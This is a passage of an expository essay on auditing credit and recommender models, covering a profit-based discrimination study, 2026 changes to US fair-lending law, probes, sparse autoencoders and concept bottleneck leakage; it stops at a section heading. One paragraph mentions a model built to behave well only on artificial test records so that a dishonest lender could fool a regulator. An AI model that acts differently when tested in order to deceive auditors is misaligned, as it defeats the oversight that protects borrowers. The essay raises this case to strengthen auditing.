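Gillis's simulation had no data on real defaults. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) uses the monthly repayments on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, all from a large US online lender. The lender's software approved and priced loans without human involvement and did not use race or gender.

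Coots and colleagues used a test based on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk correctly, riskier borrowers pay more interest and default more often, and the extra interest roughly offsets the extra losses. Loans to every group should then be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which the repayments received are worth exactly the sum lent. A loan of 1,000 that is repaid in a single payment of 1,083 a year later has a return of 8.3%.

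| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

So the lender had given Black borrowers and men relatively good terms for their risk, and women relatively bad ones. To show this, Coots and colleagues needed the repayments and each borrower's race and gender, but none of the lender's inputs. US law bars lenders from collecting race and gender for loans like these, so the platform had estimated them from borrowers' names and where they lived. An estimate of race based partly on where people live may also reflect differences between neighbourhoods.

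Comparing default rates would have been simpler than comparing profits, but it could mislead. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, and most accepted applicants in one group have a risk near 2% while most in another have a risk near 8%. The second group will default far more often even though both faced the same standard. Comparing profits avoids this problem if the lender wants the same return from everyone. This lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. But its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so its policy should have made their loans more profitable, not less.

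Coots and colleagues also considered whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and took only good offers. Using another 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and found the same pattern.

Coots and colleagues traced the gaps to miscalibration. A model is calibrated for a group if about 10% of the members it assigns a 10% risk go on to default. The lender withheld its risk score, so they trained a stand-in, a gradient-boosted model that used the lender's own features, without race or gender. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, but was about right for men and for the other racial groups. A second check, which did not need the features, compared default rates among borrowers with the same interest rate. Black borrowers defaulted more often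 than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the lender's actual score was miscalibrated in the same way.

The direction of the error supports Gillis. A race-blind model overstated the minority group's risk in the college example but understated it in these data. Nobody could have predicted the direction from a list of inputs. The result also conflicts with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's assumption that people with the same recorded features have the same risk in every group.

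Coots and colleagues needed the lender's features but did not have to interpret them. They fed the features into a new model and compared its predictions with whether borrowers repaid, which they could also have done with an embedding. However, they did not identify what the features were missing. Something absent from the data affects repayment and differs between men and women, and between Black borrowers and others. To find out what it is, an investigator would probably have to know what the existing features mean.

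Adding race and gender to the model corrected the calibration for every group. Coots and colleagues estimated the effect on applicants:

| Applicants | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 | little change |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | little change |

Using such a model would be illegal, because it would treat people differently by race and gender. Many people would also hesitate to call a change that raises prices for Black borrowers a correction. Regulators more commonly compare groups' approval rates or interest rates directly, and by that standard the same change could make the system worse. Outcome testing can measure both kinds of gap well, but it cannot show which of them is the fault.

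The profit test also has limits. It would miss a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and treated the rest fairly, because the returns would look equal. Its results also come only after borrowers have spent up to three years on the wrong terms. These loans ran through the pandemic, so the size of the gaps may not be typical.

### Replies in favour of inputs and access

Robert Bartlett, one of the co-authors of the profit study, had earlier worked with other colleagues on a way of vetting inputs, the Input Accountability Test. Gillis describes how it works. The tester splits each input into a part that predicts the target, such as creditworthiness, and a remainder:

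input = a + c × target + remainder

If the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic, the lender must drop the input. For example, an employer who needs strong workers might select tall ones. Height correlates somewhat with strength, but men also tend to be taller than women of the same strength. The remainder, which is the part of height that strength does not explain, therefore correlates with sex, and the employer must drop height. A lifting test would probably be acceptable.

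This test has a practical advantage over outcome testing, because it can identify a problematic input before it harms anyone. Gillis objects that the test is so strict that even traditional credit inputs might fail, and then lenders might not be able to set individual prices at all. But a more lenient test could pass inputs that together identify a borrower's group fairly well, such as the 20 weak proxies described earlier. If the group differences in those proxies have nothing to do with repayment, a strict tester would reject all 20, while a lenient one would pass them all.

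The Input Accountability Test also makes little sense for an embedding, because whether a coordinate passes would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. In a linear model, a rotation can gather the race-related remainder into one coordinate or spread it thinly over hundreds without changing any prediction. Anyone who wants to vet inputs one by one therefore has good reason to insist on interpretable features, even if vetting them isn't enough.

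Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues raise a different objection to judging a system from the outside. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), they argue that auditors with only black-box access will miss failures they did not think to test for and learn little about how to fix the ones they find. Auditors with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for bad cases, and can examine its parts separately. Casper and colleagues also argue for outside-the-box access, which lets auditors see documents and data from the model's development.

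This objection has some force against Gillis's hypothetical borrowers. Slack and colleagues built a model that behaved well only on artificial records, and a dishonest lender could try the same trick on a regulator. Gillis suggests that regulators keep their test data secret, which would help, but secrecy does not make artificial borrowers look real. The profit test is much harder to fool because it uses loans the lender actually made. But Casper and colleagues ask for disclosure, which does not settle whether lenders should build on legible features.

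### What US law still tests

In April 2026 the US government removed much of the legal basis for testing outcomes in consumer lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in credit, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply with it. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be illegal because of its results. The new rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Act provides for no such test. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the changes and argues that the CFPB has misread the Act.

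Disparate treatment remains illegal under the rule. Using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic still counts, but only if someone designed or applied the criterion with the intention of favouring or harming people on that basis. An auditor who shows that phone type tracks race has therefore not proved a violation of Regulation B. The auditor also needs evidence of intent, which might appear in emails and design documents but not in a points table or a set of repayments. This makes the documentation that Selbst and Barocas want more important. Readable features could help an investigator notice an odd choice and ask who made it. The rule also keeps the notices that give rejected applicants the reasons for a decision.

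Coots and colleagues found higher returns on loans to women, but that difference alone would not breach the new regulation. Courts could still decide that the Act itself covers disparate impact, because under the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision they need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

Mortgages and other loans secured on homes come under a different law, the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act does cover disparate impact. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that claims under the Act remain available regardless. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. Massachusetts reached a settlement with the student lender Earnest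 in 2025, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the federal rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington, D.C., without asking the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC, which published that report, is one of the groups representing the plaintiffs in the second suit. While the rule stands, a woman who pays too much for a personal loan because of a miscalibrated model has to rely mainly on state law, unless a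 court rejects the CFPB's reading of the Act.

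## The case for training freely and interpreting the representation afterwards

Coots and colleagues could tell that the online lender's data lacked something that affects repayment, but not what it was. Rudin's approach would not have helped them identify it, because it starts from a table of features that somebody has already thought of. A third position is that developers should let a model learn its own representation from raw data, and auditors should then work out which properties the representation contains.

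The best argument for training freely is that the representation may contain something nobody listed. A scorecard's designer decides in advance which facts could matter, and an auditor who reads the scorecard learns only about those. A model trained on every card payment might pick up a pattern that no lender had thought to record, such as a change in when wages arrive. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to studies in which models given all the available data predicted better than models given only the features people had specified. They take this gap as a sign that existing theories are incomplete, and propose extracting concepts from the richer representation and describing them in words. Developers could then use some of those concepts as inputs to the kind of interpretable model that Rudin advocates.

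### Reading a chosen property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a learned representation. Suppose an auditor suspects that a bank's customer embeddings reveal who has recently had a child. The auditor needs the embeddings of some customers and the true answer for each, perhaps from a survey. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b for which

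P(new parent) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

is high when x is the embedding of a new parent and low otherwise. Finally, the auditor computes the AUC on customers who were not in the training data. The arbitrary rotation of the coordinates does no harm here.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the internal vectors of a language model to detect requests with harmful intent. They used 4,046 requests for training and tested the probes on 3,850 others from different sources, some of them disguised with tricks that the training data did not contain. The probes were nearly perfect even on these. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered users' private attributes from recommender embeddings.

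Even a good probe can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 5% of a bank's 100,000 customers are new parents, a probe that correctly classifies 90% of new parents and 90% of everyone else will flag 4,500 new parents and 9,500 other people, so only 32% of those it flags have a new child. Training a probe also requires labels, as outcome testing does, so an auditor with no record of anyone's race cannot train a probe for race.

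### Whether the system uses what a probe can read

Belinkov (2021) describes a more basic limitation in *Probing Classifiers*. The probe is a separate model from the audited system, so it can find a property in the vectors that the system never uses. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, repeats the warning and gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. Gillis made the same distinction between being able to predict an applicant's marital status and using it.

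One way to test for use is to delete the property and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe and removed its direction from every vector. For a direction w of length one, the edited vector is

x′ = x − (w · x)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), then w · x = 7 and the edited vector is x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The product of w with every edited vector is 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. A new probe might still detect the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the process until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer, then passed the edited vectors to the layer that predicts the word.

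Deleting directions can damage a vector whatever information they carry, so they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common answer | Word prediction before deletion | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
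| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect in BERT's representations where phrases start, but deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Deleting part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions, and accuracy recovered when Elazar and colleagues supplied the part of speech as an extra input and retrained the final step. They conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because erasing those relations required deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones was almost as destructive.

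The test is also better at showing that a system uses a property than at showing that it doesn't. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that deleting the label a model had to predict did not lower its performance. When there are only a few classes, the method deletes only a few of the representation's many dimensions, and the model may still perform well using the rest. A lender's system could therefore pass such a test for marital status and still use marital status.

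### How a sparse autoencoder proposes properties

An auditor can only probe for a property that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites each vector as a few active directions out of many, in the hope that each can be named. The encoder turns a vector x into a list of activations, one per direction:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results:

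x̂ = W_dec z

The columns of W_dec are the directions. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer directions active. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

Suppose that λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 0.7, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 0.5. Training favours the second solution because it has the lower loss, which doesn't depend on whether the solution describes the customer correctly. If the first direction stands for gardening and the second for having a baby, a gardener with a new baby now appears to be a third kind of customer.

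The directions come without names. To name one, Peng and colleagues explain, researchers usually show a language model some examples that activate the direction strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They then check the answer by having a language model label more examples for that concept and measuring how well the labels agree with the activations. The names can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although the language model had described it as names of researchers and scientific authors.

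### Disappointing results on language models

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. If the directions an autoencoder finds match the concepts a language model uses, a probe built from a few of them should need less data and work better on unfamiliar cases. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 directions whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the original vectors. They chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its test score, so that the test results didn't influence the choice.

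Adding the autoencoder probes to the choice of methods brought no overall improvement, whether training data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the autoencoder probes directly with ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, or when the test data differed in kind from the training data. The autoencoder probes did worse, and in one comparison they beat the standard methods on 2.2% of data sets. One direction, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but 0.64 in French translations, a drop that an auditor who trusted the description would not have expected.

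The DeepMind team got a similar result with harmful requests. A single autoencoder direction could not fit even the training data. About 20 directions could, but they did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on the new requests. An ordinary probe also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained it on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Harmful intent was easy to read from the vectors, yet no short list of directions captured it well. A system can therefore have a property that is missing from the autoencoder's list, which should worry auditors more than the lost accuracy.

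Smith and colleagues cut back their research on sparse autoencoders after these results but kept them as a tool. The autoencoders had helped them notice accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end of a request. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that the AI-written texts in one data set tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then showed that an ordinary probe could also have revealed this. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both sparse autoencoders and probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

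Nobody knows the true list of features in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial vectors from a known list. Each vector had 100 coordinates and mixed about 20 of 3,200 features, some common and some very rare. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were common, so an auditor looking for harm to a small group of customers could easily miss it.

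Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' components at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The fact that a direction can be given a sensible name is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model uses.

Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders do poorly at detecting a concept specified in advance, but argue that they are much more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. In one of their examples, researchers trained an autoencoder on embeddings of news headlines and selected the directions that predicted reader engagement. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful. A researcher can then label the headlines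 for a proposed concept and test it without the autoencoder, so an unreliable direction does less damage when it is used to suggest concepts than when it is used to detect them.

Checking each concept on the list is a good way to deal with false leads, but it won't reveal a fault that never got onto the list. Newer methods may produce output that is easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that turns a model's internal vectors into text, but an auditor would still have to check whether the text was true.

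### Shoppers and bank customers

Embeddings of customers may be easier to take apart than those of a language model. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, treat each customer as a mixture of a few habits. If an embedding is the average of the embeddings of everything a person bought, then someone who shops 70% as a dog lover and 30% as a new parent has

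x ≈ 0.7 × (average dog-lover embedding) + 0.3 × (average new-parent embedding)

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this kind of sum. Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon tested the idea on 100,000 invented shoppers with 75 possible habits. They had a language model write the purchase histories and trained a transformer on them. A sparse autoencoder recovered directions for 73 of the 75 habits. It was less accurate at estimating each shopper's own mixture of habits, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and the best linear method could reach 0.78. An auditor would therefore learn more reliably which habits the embeddings encode than which ones apply to a particular customer.

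The test was much easier than Korznikov's, with 75 habits in 256 coordinates instead of 3,200 features in 100. The invented shoppers also had only a few habits each, as the theory assumes. Results were weaker for real shoppers. Kozaczuk and colleagues used the purchases of 5,027 US consumers, some of whom had reported in a survey that they had become parents or moved house. A language model chose the directions relevant to each event from their names alone, and the researchers then ranked the consumers by their activations on those directions. The average AUC was 0.715, and the top of the ranking contained 5.3 times as many true cases as expected by chance. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, gave an AUC of 0.713 and 4.75 times as many true cases as chance. So most of the benefit came from breaking the embeddings into parts and naming them, rather than from using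 an autoencoder to do it.

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained a matrix factorization model on Amazon fashion ratings and an autoencoder with 50 directions on its item vectors, without using any product categories. Six of the directions responded mainly to women's products. To test whether these six affect recommendations, the researchers multiplied their activations by 1.5 for 50 users, and the share of women's products among the top 50 recommendations rose from 53% to 54%. Halving the activations lowered the share to 52%. Each change amounts to half a product in a list of 50. An auditor would want to see the effect of scaling six unrelated directions before giving the result much weight.

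*Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues, 2026) measured how well embeddings of a Russian bank's customers could reproduce 43 named features written by a language model, such as the number of transactions in the last 30 days. One type of embedding captured 90% of the variation in features describing activity and 82% for spending categories, but only 45% for amounts and 33% for timing. Another type captured 94% for activity but 27% for categories.

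Adding named features to a learned representation raised the AUC for predicting which customers would leave the bank from 0.835 to 0.872. Free training may reveal what designers overlook, but this result weakens that argument because a learned representation can also lose useful facts that a list of features would have included.

None of these studies audited a system in use. The work closest to live recommenders mainly aims to save storage. In a typical example, *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (2026), Vojtěch Vančura of the recommender company Recombee and Rodrigo Alves trained embeddings to be sparse from the start. This made them ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy, or a hundred times smaller with a 2.5% loss. The active coordinates also sort products into groups that people can interpret. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for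 Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites an online test of sparse embeddings in a production system with roughly 100 million items. These results show that a company can feasibly run such embeddings, but not that they would help an auditor find more faults.

### Candidate properties and complete lists

An auditor using a deletion test might report that a probe can predict marital status from a lender's embeddings with an AUC of 0.85, and that deleting it from the embeddings changes 3% of decisions, compared with 0.2% for random directions. That would be a valuable finding about one property. A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor perhaps several hundred candidate properties, but some of their names are wrong and an unknown number of other properties are missing.

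A list of named inputs guarantees that nothing outside the list can affect the score, which neither method can do. The six facts on a six-row scorecard may still act as proxies for marital status, but an auditor with the right labels can search six columns thoroughly for any trace of it. If the six values together carry no information about marital status, the score cannot carry any either. The same logic applies to an embedding, since the final model sees only the vector. But a linear probe can miss a more complicated pattern across hundreds of coordinates, so showing that a property is absent from an embedding is much harder.

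The guarantee is only useful if the list is short and its entries are what they appear to be. A transformer that reads raw card payments also has a complete list of readable inputs, but that list excludes very little because a person's payments can reveal so much about them. A scorecard that includes an outside risk estimate, like the one in Rudin's credit data, has a similar problem.

The difference is greatest for someone contesting a decision. A borrower can check a recorded late payment against a bank statement, but no document shows what their activation should have been if a sparse autoencoder gives them 4.2 on a direction named "financial stress".

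## Concept bottleneck models and whether their concepts mean what they say

A developer can avoid puzzling directions like that one by naming the concepts before training. Concept bottleneck models do this and are a compromise between the positions described so far. The network can learn for itself how to spot unsteady income in thousands of card payments, but its output can depend only on concepts from a list that people wrote. If the design works as intended, the list is as complete as a scorecard's.

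### From an X-ray to a list of concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea under this name and tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. One network, g, turns the raw input x into concepts, and a smaller model, f, turns the concepts into a prediction:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

For the knees, c is a list of ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones, and y is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, c is a list of 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and y is one of 200 species. People have to label the concepts in the training data, but the model predicts them for new cases.

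Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns separately from the true concepts. In sequential training, g comes first and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

loss = error in y + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts when that improves the final prediction. Joint training misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. On the knee data, the three methods were about equally accurate, and none did worse than an unrestricted network.

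Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network and then used linear probes to read the bird attributes from it. The probes got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models, so a developer who already knows which concepts matter does better to train with them than to look for them afterwards. In another test, each species appeared against its own kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of these birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the background is a poor clue to whether a bird has it.

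### Correcting a concept

Suppose that f is the formula

grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

with both concepts on a scale from 0 to 3. (Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for this step.) For one patient, the model predicts 1 for narrowing and 2.5 for bone spurs, so the grade is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. Replacing 2.5 with 0 and applying the formula again gives a grade of 0.6. Researchers call this an intervention.

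An intervention changes only a value inside the model. For example, swelling might be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling would then improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling itself would not help the joint. Similarly, a concept in a lending model may not be a reliable guide to what a borrower should change.

Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best when all ten were corrected, because its f had learned from true concept values. In a joint model with a small λ of 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the error slightly larger, which suggests that f depended on something other than the concepts.

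A program, not a radiologist or birdwatcher, made the corrections in these tests by copying the correct values from the data set. In the knee data, most of those values came from a single radiologist. The bird results are harder to interpret, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird the attributes typical of its species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. Each correction was therefore based partly on the species, which the model was supposed to predict. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason, and because real experts would sometimes misjudge an attribute.

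### How 0.62 can mean something different from 0.58

Most concept bottleneck models give each concept a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The exact score can carry information that the concept's name does not describe, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a lender's network reads bank transactions and scores customers on the concept "steady income". Two customers have steady incomes, but one scores 0.58 and the other 0.62. The network scores older customers slightly higher because their spending differs in other ways. If older customers also repay more often, f, the part of the model that predicts repayment from the concept scores, can predict better by giving "steady income" a large weight. With a weight of 50, the gap of 0.04 adds 2 to the log-odds of repayment, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. An auditor would see a difference in "steady income" when the customers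 actually differ in age.

Leakage also makes it dangerous to correct the score. Suppose the second customer sends in payslips, and a loan officer changes the score from 0.62 to 1. The payslips only confirm what the model had already predicted, yet the log-odds rise by 0.38 × 50 = 19, and the model predicts that the customer will almost certainly repay.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so knowing their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network learned to make that distinction from the two concept scores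 with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Joint training could not explain this result, because the first network was never given the odd-or-even labels. Its scores reflected how much each digit resembled a four or a five, which gave the second network information about which digit it was.

Mahinpei and colleagues' next experiment suggests a general test for leakage. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck model only two of three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and the task was to predict whether at least two of the three were true. If both given concepts are true, the answer is yes. If neither is true, the answer is no. If only one is true, the answer depends on the missing concept. Half of the yes cases and half of the no cases fall into this uncertain group, so a random yes case and a random no case are both uncertain a quarter of the time. Those pairs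 can only be ranked by chance, so the best possible AUC from these two concepts alone is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.875.

A network given the two true concepts reached exactly this figure. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept as well. The weights in f would also have misled an auditor, because they overstated the importance of one of the two concepts.

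Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same comparison as a definition:

leakage = accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor that has only the true concepts

They count a negative result as zero. The test is convincing when a model beats the limit, but a model that stays below it may still leak, because it could predict some concepts badly and make up part of the loss with leaked information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes a more direct measure of how much the scores reveal about the outcome to someone who already knows the true concepts. In the lending example, an auditor would take only customers who really have a steady income and check whether a score of 0.62 still predicts better repayment than 0.58. Both tests need true concept values for a sample of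 cases.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 can reduce leakage but does not always prevent it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Models with unrounded scores were highly accurate, while the accuracy of models with rounded scores fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded concepts can leak when there are enough of them. They used meaningless concepts that divided the images at random, and a modest number of yes-or-no answers captured much of what distinguished the images. Twenty such answers allow about a million combinations, so a long list of concepts can identify a case quite precisely even when every score is rounded.

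### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from how developers train these models. Training rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole input and still satisfy the training objective.

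Their remedy adds a penalty for any variation in the score that the concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, each score has a target of 3 if the true answer is yes and −3 if it is no, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. The scores of the two customers with steady incomes would both be pulled towards 3. Random noise added to each score then masks the small difference that remains. A setting called γ controls the penalty's strength.

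To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some known facts about the images off the concept list. They measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with the strictest version of their own.

| Images | Hidden information, ordinary model | Hidden information, strict model | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, strict model |
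|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the robot-arm images, the ordinary model identified an object's shape with 99.9% accuracy, even though the concepts it was supposed to use contain little information about shape. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably argue that the fall to 24.9% is no loss, because the higher figure came from information outside the listed concepts. An operator who trusted the concept names would have badly misunderstood how the system decided.

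The penalty was much less effective on everyday photographs, where nearly all the hidden information remained. The photographs also had machine-made concepts, taken from a list extracted with the language model GPT-3. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. A bank's transaction records probably resemble the photographs more than the computer-drawn shapes, so a lender could not assume that the penalty had worked.

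Interventions also worked better. In the ordinary model, correcting more concepts sometimes increased the error. Models with a weak or moderate penalty generally responded best to corrections, but all the methods performed about equally on the animal images, where little information had leaked.

Removing unwanted information does not always reduce accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalised the information that concepts retain about the raw input, and a jointly trained model's accuracy on birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. Any loss of accuracy should depend mainly on how much of the information needed for the answer is missing from the concept list.

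### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labelling concepts is expensive and developers can't foresee every concept that a task will need. If the list for classifying animals omits scales, a model that uses only that list will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga would let the model use the missing information, provided that it stays separate from the concepts that people might want to correct.

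This "benign leakage" has two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the model keeps everything useful that the concepts miss:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here X is the raw input, and I(Y; R | C) is how much the leftover information R reveals about the outcome Y to someone who already knows the concepts C. The other condition, localisation, is that the model's information about a concept is in the part that an intervention changes. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both conditions by adding to the training loss the error in the final prediction when every concept is set to its true value. This trains the network to predict accurately after its concepts are corrected.

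The main test was identifying birds using only 22 of the usual attributes. A hybrid model had those 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers that could encode any information. With the extra training term, it identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well as that model and gained more from interventions. Without the extra term, interventions on large hybrid models helped little.

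Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. The hybrid and the pure model shared 4.31 of the five on average, while two pure models with different random starting points shared 4.45. On this evidence, the hybrid used the named concepts in much the same way as a model that most researchers would call interpretable.

That is a good reply to the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but it is less convincing as a reply to an auditor. The hybrid correctly classified 26 more birds in every 100 than the pure model, although its concepts were no more accurate, so much of its performance must have come from something other than the 22 named concepts. Five large weights can match while 500 small ones together have a large effect, as Gillis's weak proxies did. In a lending model, the unlabelled numbers could include marital status.

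Espinosa Zarlenga answers that an incomplete list of concepts prevents any model from fully explaining its predictions, whether it leaks or not. But a model without leakage can fully explain its own decision, even if that decision is wrong because the list is too short. An applicant who wants to know which factors counted needs only that explanation. A radiologist who wants the best grade, and can add a hint about bone spurs, may reasonably prefer the leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the worry that leaked information could include misleading shortcuts, arguing that all neural networks have this problem.

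A model can respond well to interventions without a bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the extra term, and it learned to respond to corrections even though no part of it was trained to predict the concepts. Marcinkevičs et al. (2023), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, after some further training, can respond to interventions as well as concept bottleneck models and make better predictions. Developers who mainly want experts to be able to steer a model may therefore not need a bottleneck. The distinctive advantage of a bottleneck is its closed list of concepts, but leakage removes that advantage.

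### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

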